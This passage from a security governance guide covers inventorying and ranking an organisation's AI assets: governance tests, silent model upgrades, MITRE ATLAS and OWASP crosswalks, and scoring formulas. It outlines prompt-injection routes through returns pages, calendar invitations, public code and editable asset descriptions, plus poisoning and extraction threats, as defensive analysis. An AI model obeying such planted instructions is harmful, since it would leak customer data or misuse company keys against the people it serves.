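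The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI. That September, its inspector general drew attention to a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general believed the project was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had not yet convened its AI governance board, the obvious body to settle such a dispute. Risk tiers are of little use until the team has also added missing systems to the inventory.

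### Origin, testing and logs

For a self-hosted model, the origin test depends mainly on whether the file's hash matches one the publisher released. Without a published hash to compare it with, the file's hash only identifies the file. For the fraud classifier, the shop needs a list of the datasets used to build the current version.

It makes sense to pass a rented model's inventory entry if it names the provider and exact release, marks the training data as undisclosed, and records who accepted that when approving the use. Providers rarely disclose all their training data, so requiring full disclosure would fail almost every rented model and give the team no useful information.

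A security test's results apply only to the setup that the testers tried. OWASP advises recording the test data, the assumed threats, the model version, the configuration and the operating context with every result. A provider's published safety tests cover the model but not the shop's system prompt, returns index or refund function. An asset that passes the governance check can still be insecure, because passing means only that the team knows about the faults in the report, even if nobody has repaired them.

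A general assurance is even weaker evidence. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails in place, but NASA's updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

A reviewer can check the logs by picking one of last week's refunds and looking for the customer's request, the retrieved passages, the model version and the call to the refund function. AWS's default log would show that "refund-svc" called a model, but not the text of the prompt or response, so the shop depends on the assistant's own log for the rest. The shop also has to keep that log for as long as a problem might go unnoticed, which can be months.

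Removing only the chat window when retiring a system leaves behind a service identity, a provider's key, an index, a nightly job and a log of customers' details. The team can find all of these by following the links in the inventory. OMB has agencies list a retired use in one further annual inventory and never reuse its identifier. The shop should copy the rule against reuse in particular, because a reused identifier could attach old approvals and test results to a new system.

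### A new model under the same name

Suppose the refund assistant calls its model by an alias for whichever release the provider currently prefers, rather than by the fixed name of one release.

1. In March, testers plant 200 instructions in content that the assistant reads, and none of them works. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 1.5%. The assistant passes on security testing.
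2. In June, the provider points the alias to a new release. The endpoint's address, the shop's code, the system prompt and the alias all stay the same, so nothing changes in the inventory.
3. In July, an auditor asks for the security test. The shop produces the March report, and the model name on it matches the one in the inventory.

The report is genuine, but the model it describes no longer runs, so the asset went from passing to failing in June without anyone at the shop doing anything. The shop has made no injection attempts against the running version and therefore doesn't know how often they would succeed. The new release may well resist injection better than the old one, but it may also misread dates in the returns policy or write refund amounts in a format that the refund function parses incorrectly.

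A fixed name is the simplest protection, because the model then changes when the shop edits its own settings. Providers eventually retire old releases, so this only postpones the upgrade, but the shop can plan for a retirement date. If only an alias is available, the application can log the model identifier returned with each answer and raise an alert when it changes. This works only if the identifier specifies the exact release.

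The shop can automate the rest of the comparison with hashes. When the testers finish, software computes a hash of the exact model release, system prompt, tool list and settings, and stores it with the report. Every night it recomputes the hash from the live system. If the two differ, the answer to the testing question becomes "no" until someone retests. The hash should also cover the list of people who can edit the returns index's sources, but not the index's contents, which change nightly.

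A fingerprint would still not detect changes the provider makes around the model, such as a new safety filter. Sending the same 50 questions every day could reveal some of these changes. The answers will vary a little anyway, so the shop would need to decide how large a shift to investigate.

Retesting can start with the 200 saved attempts, which take little effort to replay. But the testers wrote them while testing the old release, so another 200 failures would be weaker evidence than the first 200. Retesting should also include new attacks.

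### Who holds the evidence

The customer can always name an owner and approve a use. For the other tests, much of the evidence may belong to a supplier.

| Test | Rented model | Self-hosted model | AI inside bought software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Customer records the release and asks about training data | Customer checks the file and asks its developer about training data | Customer asks which model the vendor uses and where it came from |
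| Security testing | Customer tests the application and asks for tests of the model | Customer tests both | Customer asks for tests, and runs its own if the contract allows |
| Logs | Customer logs the application and asks what the provider keeps | Customer keeps them | Customer exports what the vendor offers |
| Retirement | Customer removes its own parts and asks for deletion of the rest | Customer removes everything | Customer closes the account and asks for deletion |

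Customers depend most heavily on the supplier when they buy software. The shop's scheduling vendor can replace the model behind its assistant, and the shop may never see even an alias for the model. OWASP advises customers to turn controls they can't implement themselves into supplier requirements and to verify the evidence. For the scheduling program, the contract could require notice before a model change, a dated test report that names the version, and deletion of data within a fixed period. A certificate on the vendor's website doesn't replace the test report. If the vendor refuses to provide the report, the shop can still limit the program's access to its calendars.

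An organisation can also judge a model's results without the vendor's help. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, and recommends continuing to check whether their models are accurate and fit for purpose. One way to do this is to compare a model's output with what happened. A shop with an AI refund assistant could also have a person decide 100 past refunds again each month, without seeing the assistant's decisions. That would reveal poor decisions, but not a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

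### Company data in unapproved services

The meeting-notes service that a marketing employee connected to the company calendar fails the ownership and approval tests, and the shop has no evidence for the others. The service also has a copy of whatever it has already read.

The shop would have agreed terms with an approved supplier covering that copy. Under OMB's memo, US agencies' contracts should stop vendors from using government data to improve commercial products without express permission. The marketing employee probably accepted the service's standard terms, which may allow it to use the shop's data this way. If the calendar contains personal data, EU data protection law generally requires a written contract with a company that processes it on the shop's behalf.

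The team should first establish what data the service could have received. The access grant sets the outer limit, which here is the calendar, and network records may show how much data left and when. If an employee pasted text into a chatbot, there may be no access grant, and the employee's own account is often the best evidence, which is another reason not to begin with threats of punishment.

Revoking the grant stops the service from reading anything new but doesn't delete what it already has. The shop has to request deletion and ask whether the service used the data to train a model, since removing it from a trained model is much harder. The shop usually can't verify the answer, so the entry should record "deletion confirmed by supplier" and the date, not that the data no longer exists.

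### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act doesn't require an ordinary company to list all its AI. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed those duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including AI in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

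Providers of high-risk systems will need technical documentation, including a plan for monitoring the system after release. Organisations that use these systems will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The shop's fraud model is probably outside the high-risk list, which covers credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud. The list would include a tool that sorts job applications. The shop has to check whether anyone is using such a tool, so in practice it needs an inventory, even though the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

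Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Lawyers would need to decide whether an unannounced model upgrade counts as such a change. The exemption matters to the tests because a company without a version history would struggle to argue either side.

The provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It's hard to see how a company that downloads an open-weight model would get such an agreement. A company that turns another provider's system into a high-risk one can normally demand that provider's cooperation, unless the provider has clearly ruled out that kind of change. The terms of use therefore belong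 with the evidence for the approval.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is voluntary, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. Its controls include documenting the data, tools and computing resources behind AI systems, recording where data came from, logging events and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. A company may omit controls if it can justify doing so, and it decides which parts of the organisation the certificate covers. A customer who receives a certificate should therefore ask for its scope and the list of omitted controls.

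US federal agencies have the most explicit inventory duty. It began with an executive order, and Congress later put it into law, according to FedScoop. For the 2025 inventories, OMB required agencies to list AI in development, in pilots, in use or recently retired, whether it stood alone or was part of other software, with exceptions for areas such as national security and some research. Agencies were to include any use they were unsure about. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 2,133 at 41 the year before. That is a 69% increase, although the article calls it more than double, and part of it comes from wider reporting. Quality has also been a problem, and GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, had earlier recommended that fifteen agencies update their inventories to include required information.

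A security team that copied the federal format would miss details it needs, although the format is a sensible way to tell the public what the government does with AI. OMB's fields cover the vendor, the training data and whether the use involves personal information, but not the model version, so an entry could remain accurate in every field after a silent upgrade. Agencies may also report 20 common kinds of commercial AI collectively, including code generation, unless a use is high-impact. An agency with a thousand coding agents, each able to read the files on someone's laptop, could therefore report them in a single line, which would be little help in finding a compromised agent.

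Banks have kept inventories of their models for years. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. In the new version, they describe a comprehensive inventory of models in use or under development as common practice, and they recommend clear responsibilities and validation, normally before a model's first use. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

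It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier but not an assistant that can move money after reading a stranger's email. Banks are supposed to cover such systems with their own risk controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced a planned request for information on these systems in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Financial Express points out that such a request would not impose new rules.

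### The objection that this rewards paperwork

A governance gap, such as a missing owner, has no attacker or method, so it seems odd to list it beside attacks. Doing so may also be harmful, because a team with three columns to improve will start with the easiest, and filling in an owner and a risk tier is far easier than rebuilding an assistant's permissions. The shop could pass all five tests while "refund-svc" still had access to the full customer table. The federal relabelling shows how easily a compliance list can get shorter without any change to the software.

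Governance gaps can account for most of the difference in harm between two identical attacks, because nobody can repair or investigate an asset without an owner or logs. Suppose the same planted instruction succeeds against two assistants, and each reads 14 customers' records. The first has an owner, who switches it off within an hour and uses the log to identify the 14 customers. The second has no owner or log. The security team spends three weeks finding someone who knows how to stop it, and then can't establish which records it read, so the company has to treat all 200,000 customers as affected. Under EU data protection law, the company generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it.

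AI can cause harm without an attacker, as when an airline's chatbot misstated the airline's fare policy. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related argument that, in public services, risk assessments and ways to seek redress affect whether people experience AI as helpful or as an unaccountable gatekeeper.

The reply's point about consequences and the objection's point about the incentive are both right, so the team should keep governance as a separate category and never let good records offset exposure to an attack. It should also prefer demonstrations to completed forms, because they are harder to fake. For example, an owner could switch off a test copy of the assistant, or a reviewer could trace a real refund.

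The April deadline changed which AI some agencies were running. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of federal standards, and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment. This shows that a rule with a deadline can get systems switched off, but not that those systems would have caused harm or that governance controls reduce the number of incidents.

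In IBM's 2025 breach report, 97% of the organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what share of organisations without an incident also lacked them. If that share were also 97%, the figure would show no benefit from the controls. If it were 80%, the odds of an incident would be about eight times as high without the controls as with them. Access controls are also more like the permission limits that restrain a manipulated agent than like an owner's name or an approval date.

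A company with many assets could collect better evidence by randomly choosing half of them to get owners, logs and current tests first. It could then compare how long incidents last in each half and how many incidents customers or other outsiders discover first. These measures would be fairer than the number of reported incidents, which will probably be higher for assets with better logs.

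## Assigning categories to assets and ranking them: a worked example

A team with 150 assets can't meet to discuss each one, so it needs rules that turn inventory fields into categories and that two people would apply the same way. OWASP publishes a decision tree for a similar purpose. Its questions include who trains the model, who runs it and whether it can trigger actions, and each answer leads to a list of threats to consider. The rules below use similar questions but sort assets into only three categories.

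| Category | The asset belongs in it if | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack: evasion | The model sorts, scores or detects things, and an outsider supplies some of its input | Model, input sources |
| Adversarial attack: poisoning | An outsider can change data that the model learns from or retrieves | Links to datasets and to everyone who can edit them |
| Adversarial attack: extraction and privacy | The model or its training data is confidential, and an outsider can see the model's answers | Origin, outward channels, network exposure |
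| Adversarial attack: malicious file | The organisation loads the model file itself, and the file can run code or an outsider can replace it | Origin, version and hash, links to the folder |
| Prompt injection | The asset includes a language model, and an outsider's text or media can reach it | Model, input sources |
| Governance gap | The asset fails at least one of the five governance tests | Owner, approval status, origin, test reports, logs |

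An outsider here is anyone without authority to decide how the asset behaves, which can include a colleague in another department. The team applies every rule to every asset, even after one matches.

A match means only that an attack is possible. OWASP's example is a patient who sends in a photograph of a skin condition for diagnosis. The evasion rule applies because the patient supplies the input. A patient who wants the right diagnosis has no reason to fool the model, but one who could claim compensation for a faked condition does. The team therefore records the match and then judges how serious it is.

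### When a field is empty

Each condition is answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". A rule with two conditions gives "no" if either answer is "no", "yes" if both are "yes", and "unknown" otherwise. An asset belongs in the adversarial category if any of the category's four rules gives "yes", and is excluded only if all four give "no".

A blank field in the inventory doesn't always leave a category unknown. If nobody has recorded the fraud classifier's input sources, the team still knows that prompt injection doesn't apply, because the asset has no language model. The team can't tell whether evasion applies until someone finds out where the inputs come from. The governance category is never unknown, because an asset with missing evidence fails that test.

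An asset whose input sources are unknown must not count as safe. Suppose the shop knows the input sources of 110 assets and finds that 44 of them, or 40%, are open to prompt injection. If it counts the other 40 assets as safe, it will report 44 out of 150, or 29%. If those 40 are open at the same rate as the rest, the report leaves out 16 vulnerable assets. The number left out is probably higher, because unofficial assets tend to have the most blank fields and nobody has restricted what reaches them. Counting unknowns as safe would also reward people for leaving fields blank.

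If every unknown counts as a confirmed weakness, nearly everything on the list becomes urgent, and the list doesn't help anyone decide what to do first. It works better to keep "unknown" as a separate result, restrict the asset as if the answer were "yes", and give a named person a deadline for finding out.

### Classification by type of asset

Some inventory entries are not targets themselves but can pass an attack on to something else.

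| Asset type | Adversarial attack | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Model or endpoint | Apply all four rules | Apply the rule if it is a language model |
| Agent | Apply the rules to its model and to the data it retrieves | Open in nearly every case |
| Tool or MCP server | Rarely a target | Can pass instructions to every agent connected to it |
| Dataset | Can poison any model trained on it | Can pass instructions to any agent that retrieves from it |
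| Vector store | Can supply false facts | Can supply planted instructions |
| System prompt | Rarely a target | Anyone who can edit it can instruct the model directly |
| Notebook or pipeline | Can poison a training set or load a malicious file | Can copy planted text into an index |
| Key or service identity | Not a target | Determines what a manipulated agent can do |

Any of these assets can also have a governance gap. The inventory links each dataset or tool to the assets it could affect, so the team can often fix several assets at once. If three agents retrieve from the same returns index, restricting who can edit the returns pages protects all three.

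### MITRE ATLAS

Three categories are enough for sorting assets but too broad for choosing defences, so for that the team can use a catalogue of specific attacks. The best known is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It lists attackers' goals (tactics) and methods (techniques), along with countermeasures and real cases. It is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which many security teams already use.

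ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques in September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS*, a copy of the May 2026 data, lists 101. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. MITRE's data file (2026) is at version 2026.07. A team that copies ATLAS codes into its inventory should record the version, or it won't know which assets to check against newer techniques.

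Each technique also has a maturity level. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The levels help a team decide what to test first, but attackers may use a technique long before anyone reports it.

### Crosswalks between catalogues

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one threat or control catalogue with those of another. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, sorted attacks on AI into eleven types and matched them with both ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The shop could use these matches:

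| Finding | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | AML.T0015 | NISTAML.022 and .025 |
| Poisoned training data | AML.T0020 | Five codes, including NISTAML.013 |
| Model extraction | AML.T0024.002 | NISTAML.031 |
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000 | NISTAML.033 |
| Model file that runs code | AML.T0011.000 | No match |
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051 | NISTAML.018, or .015 if indirect |

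The matches are rarely one to one. NIST sorts attacks partly by the attacker's aim, so the same method can appear several times. Kiribuchi and colleagues found three codes for model poisoning alone. A spreadsheet that allows only one NIST code per asset would lose information.

A blank in a crosswalk can also mislead. In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues named five attacks that ATLAS lacked:

- attribute inference, which deduces a missing fact about someone in the training data
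- property inference, which estimates a characteristic of the whole training set
- prompt stealing, which reconstructs a hidden prompt from the model's output
- adversarial fine-tuning, which uses further training to make a model misbehave
- Rowhammer, which changes stored values by rapidly accessing nearby computer memory

ATLAS has added dozens of techniques since then and may now include some of these, so the team should search the latest release before calling them missing. Property inference could matter to the shop, because its fraud classifier might reveal what share of past orders were fraudulent.

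OWASP's crosswalks are more useful for finding controls. Appendix A of its 2026 list of language-model risks maps each of the ten risks to other catalogues. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* counts nine such catalogues. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names several, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, NIST's risk management framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. It does not name NIST's attack taxonomy, so the shop would still need the tables by Kiribuchi and colleagues to find the NIST codes for an attack. OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks.

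For the support chatbot, the team could start from "prompt injection", use the ATLAS code to find real cases to test against, and then check Appendix A for the controls an auditor will ask about. The coding agent also needs OWASP's separate list for agents. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP recommends that list for any model with tools, lasting memory and permission to execute actions. The fraud classifier isn't a language model, so neither list was written for it. A missing owner has no ATLAS code, because ATLAS covers what attackers do.

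### A taxonomy that includes governance

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, tried to cover security and governance in one scheme. The scheme groups 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, bias, unreliable outputs, drift (a model becoming less accurate as the world changes), supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler links each domain to the kinds of loss it can cause, such as legal costs or damage to reputation, so that security staff and lawyers can discuss the same event.

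Huwyler applied the scheme to 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, and all of them fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 and unreliable outputs for 36. The perfect fit is weak evidence that the scheme works, because misuse is a broad domain that includes prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved AI. These need different responses, so the shop would have to split the domain before using it. A harder test would be to have several people classify the same incidents separately and measure how often they agree. The shop can test its own rules this way by giving two people the same 20 assets.

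### What the three categories leave out

Huwyler's scheme covers bias, drift and unreliable outputs, which the shop's three categories largely miss. For example, a fraud classifier could unfairly block customers from one district even if its records were perfect and nobody had attacked it. The governance tests would identify who has to deal with the complaint, but they would not detect the unfairness.

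Stolen keys are a more immediate omission. A thief who copies the chatbot's key from a code repository can run up charges on the shop's account without fooling any model. Ordinary cloud misconfigurations are similar, such as making a storage bucket of customer complaints public. OWASP regards AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security program, so the shop should send these cases to the people who already handle leaked passwords and open buckets. They need to know which buckets and keys belong to AI assets, which they can look up in the inventory.

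Vector stores deserve particular attention. OWASP warns that someone who can read the stored embeddings may be able to reconstruct the original text without querying the model. A misconfigured index can therefore leak documents even if the documents themselves are well protected.

Runaway consumption also falls partly outside the categories, because a programming mistake can cause it without any attacker. An agent that retries a failed request every two seconds, at five cents an attempt, will make 43,200 requests a day and cost $2,160. The spending limit that protects the shop from attackers would stop this too. OWASP, which calls the problem unbounded consumption, moved it up four places in its 2026 list.

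A model's output can also carry an ordinary web attack, such as a script that runs when a browser displays the answer. Web developers already know how to make text safe to display, but someone has to tell them to treat the model's answers as untrusted.

The simplest solution is a fourth column, "other security problems", which the team fills in from its existing scans. Without it, an asset that matches none of the rules could look safe even though its key is on a public website.

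### Six assets at the shop

Five of the six assets below are familiar. The team found the sixth, a fine-tuned language model, when they finally got permission to list models in the analytics account. Someone had trained it on several years of customer complaints, including names and addresses, and never registered it.

The support chatbot is the refund assistant with three fixes: a named engineer now owns it, the shop has capped its refunds, and it can no longer read the full customer table.

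| Asset | Adversarial attack | Prompt injection | Governance tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial coding agent with cloud keys | No | Yes, through web pages and other people's code | Four: all except ownership |
| Unofficial public model server | Yes, because strangers can replace its model | Yes, but it has no tools | All five |
| Support chatbot | Yes, through the returns pages | Yes, through customers and the returns pages | One: its model has changed since the security test |
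| Assistant in bought software | Unknown, because the vendor may train on customers' calendars | Yes, through calendar invitations | Three: origin, security testing, and logs and retirement |
| Fraud classifier | Yes, through orders | No | None |
| Unlisted fine-tuned model | Yes, because it learned from customers' complaints | No, because only the data team can send it text | All five |

The public server fails the ownership test. The team knows which data scientist rented it, but that person considers it an abandoned experiment and hasn't accepted responsibility for it.

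To rank the assets, the team gives each one an exposure score, E, and an impact score, I.

| Score | Exposure | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker would first need access inside the company | Small harm that is easy to reverse |
| 2 | Outsiders can reach it, but with limited control or at a cost per attempt | Harm that stays within one system or below a set limit |
| 3 | Anyone can reach it freely and repeatedly | Harm that spreads, affects many customers or has no set limit |

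An asset may be open to several kinds of attack. The team scores the exposure and impact of each kind separately and keeps the pair of scores with the highest product, so it never multiplies the exposure of one attack by the impact of another. For example, strangers could have poisoned the fine-tuned model through their complaints, but nothing at the shop relies on its answers. The worst case is that someone extracts customers' details from the model, which has an impact of 3 but an exposure of only 1.

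The priority score, P, also takes in the number of failed governance tests, G:

P = E × I × (1 + G/5)

The last part runs from 1, for an asset that passes every test, to 2, for one that fails them all. The formula is only an illustration, and no evidence supports these scales or the decision to let poor governance double a score.

| Asset | E | I | G | P | Rank | E × I | Rank without G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
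| Unofficial coding agent with cloud keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16.2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Unofficial public model server | 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 | Joint 2 |
| Support chatbot | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7.2 | 3 | 6 | Joint 2 |
| Assistant in bought software | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Fraud classifier | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Joint 5 | 6 | Joint 2 |
| Unlisted fine-tuned model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Joint 5 | 3 | 6 |

The coding agent ranks first with or without G. It reads text that anyone can publish, and its keys open the shop's cloud account. Dropping G creates a three-way tie for second place among the public server, the chatbot and the fraud classifier. The assistant in bought software falls from fourth to fifth, and the fine-tuned model falls to last.

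The fraud classifier gains most from dropping G, which shows a fault in the formula. With G included, the classifier ranks below the bought assistant partly because its owners keep good records. Good records never lower an asset's score, because the multiplier can't go below 1, but gaps in other assets' records can raise those assets above it. It would be better to rank by E × I and use G only to break ties. The order is then the coding agent, the public server, the chatbot, the fraud classifier, the bought assistant and the fine-tuned model.

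### One fact can change the order

The score for the bought assistant uses only confirmed facts, and the shop doesn't know whether the vendor trains its model on customers' calendars. If the vendor does, any of its other customers could try to extract the shop's appointments from the model. Exposure would rise to 3 and the score to 3 × 2 × 1.6 = 9.6, enough for third place. The team should write "6.4, possibly 9.6" in the ranking, because writing only 6.4 would mean assuming that the vendor doesn't train on calendars.

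The public server has an impact of 2 because the data scientist says it holds no company keys. If it does hold keys, its score becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and it overtakes the coding agent. The fine-tuned model would also score 18 if someone gave it a public endpoint, which would move it from joint last to first.

Links between the assets can have the same effect. The coding agent's keys might also let it query the fine-tuned model. An attacker who planted instructions in a public code library could then use the agent to reach the complaints, and an exposure score of 1 for the model would be far too low. The team should check what the keys give access to before relying on the model's low rank. Limiting that access would reduce the risk to both assets.

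### The objection to multiplying scores

The scores 1, 2 and 3 are ordinal, so they give an order but don't measure the distance between levels. An exposure of 3 is worse than an exposure of 1, but multiplying the scores treats it as three times as bad, without evidence that it is.

The ranking can depend on which numbers the team assigns to the levels. Suppose the team calls its highest level 4 instead of 3 but keeps the order and definitions of the levels the same. The fraud classifier now scores 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 and the fine-tuned model 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, while the bought assistant stays at 6.4 and drops from fourth to last. The top three keep their places.

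The six assets form 15 pairs, and the order of five of them holds however the team numbers its levels, provided that a worse level always gets a higher number. The coding agent is at least as bad as the chatbot, the bought assistant and the fraud classifier on all three measures, and worse on at least one. The same is true of the public server compared with the chatbot and the bought assistant. The order of the other ten pairs depends on the arithmetic, so a cautious team would present it as a judgement.

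Huwyler cites research that found risk matrices, which combine rough ratings of likelihood and impact, to be arbitrary and inconsistent. The proposed alternative is to estimate how often each event will happen and what it will cost, then simulate many possible years to see the range of losses. These two numbers can be multiplied because both have real units. If thieves get 40 orders of $300 each past the fraud classifier in a year, the shop loses $12,000, while 100 manipulated refunds would cost it $5,000. On these invented figures, the classifier should rank above the chatbot, the reverse of their order under the formula.

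Real figures are hard to find. The shop can cap the cost of a refund, but it has no good estimate of how many attackers will try. An estimate in dollars can look more reliable than a score of 3 even when both are based on the same guess. But it gives people something specific to argue about, and the shop can compare it with its actual losses at the end of the year.

### Two published scoring systems

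*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more elaborate method for scoring weaknesses in AI systems. It also starts by multiplying likelihood by impact, but then applies an exponential function that gives extra weight to severe risks. It then adjusts for the setting, governance, technical exposure, conditions of use and the risk that remains after repairs. Finally, it combines the estimates statistically and runs simulations to show how much the result could vary.

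Muhammad and colleagues used more than 1,200 documented incidents to sort weaknesses into 29 groups. The groups are well supported because they reflect failures that have happened. The incidents don't establish that a weakness with a higher score will cause more harm, which would require comparing scores with outcomes. The simulations also leave the objection about ordinal scores unresolved, because they can show what happens if a likelihood of 3 should have been 2 but not how much worse a 3 is than a 2.

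Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, scored assets instead of weaknesses, which is closer to what the shop needs. They work at Sola Security, which sells security software. Their system first measures how exposed an asset is, based on its faulty settings and possible attack paths. It then adjusts the score for how much the asset matters, including its business role, its data and what else an attacker could reach from it. That last factor should catch a case like the coding agent's access to the fine-tuned model.

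Engelberg and colleagues also warn against adding up different kinds of severity rating. They convert each signal to a number between 0 and 1, with diminishing returns for repeated evidence, so going from one attack path to three changes the score a lot, while going from 30 to 40 barely changes it. A language model adjusts the severity of individual findings. It might downgrade a warning about a public storage bucket if the bucket exists to serve public images. Fixed formulas then combine the results, so a reviewer can retrace the calculation.

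The system was tested on a snapshot of a working environment with 131,625 resources of 178 types. Its settings were varied and parts of it were removed to see how the scores changed. The scores responded as the designers intended. For instance, rare evidence of a usable attack path raised an asset's score, and the language model's adjustments didn't push large numbers of assets to extreme scores.

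These tests are a larger version of dropping G from the shop's formula. They show what each part of the calculation does, but not whether attackers would do the most damage to the highest-scoring assets. To find out, someone could hire testers who haven't seen the scores, give them equal time on each asset, and compare their results with the ranking. The shop could do this with its six assets, but it would need many more for the result to mean much.

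The language model in such a system also belongs in the inventory. If it reads descriptions that other people can edit, someone could add an instruction to rate their own asset as harmless.

### First actions, and tests that could prove the team wrong

Each classification depends on a few facts that the team can check. The tests below can show that a score or category is wrong, and several take only minutes.

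| Asset | First action | Test that could prove the classification wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial coding agent with cloud keys | Revoke the keys and issue short-lived ones for a test account only | As the agent's own user, tell it to list the production account's resources with the old keys before revoking them. If the account refuses, the impact may be below 3 |
| Unofficial public model server | Block access from the internet and keep a copy of the disk | Search the copy for company keys and data. Finding any could raise the impact to 3 |
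| Support chatbot | Repeat the injection tests on the model that now runs | Log in as "refund-svc" and request another customer's record. If the database returns it, the permission limit has failed |
| Assistant in bought software | Ask the vendor whether it trains on customers' calendars, and block outside invitations until it answers | Send an invitation containing a harmless code word from an outside account, then ask the assistant for the word. If it can't find the word, invitations may not reach the model |
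| Fraud classifier | Send orders that score just below the limit to a person | Give testers a private copy and let them change only what a customer can change. If they can't get known frauds past it, the exposure may be 1 |
| Unlisted fine-tuned model | Prevent anyone from deploying it, and find out who trained it | Try to query it from accounts outside the data team, including with the coding agent's keys. If any attempt works, the exposure is above 1 |

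The test gives the coding agent a direct order from its user instead of a planted instruction, which may fail only because the model didn't follow it that time. If the agent can't reach the production account even when its own user tells it to, a stranger's instruction can't make it do so with the same keys.

The team doesn't have to follow the ranking strictly. OWASP recommends starting with the highest risks but also making cheap, quick repairs. If nobody needs the fine-tuned model, the shop can delete it and its spare copies on the first morning, even though it ranked last.
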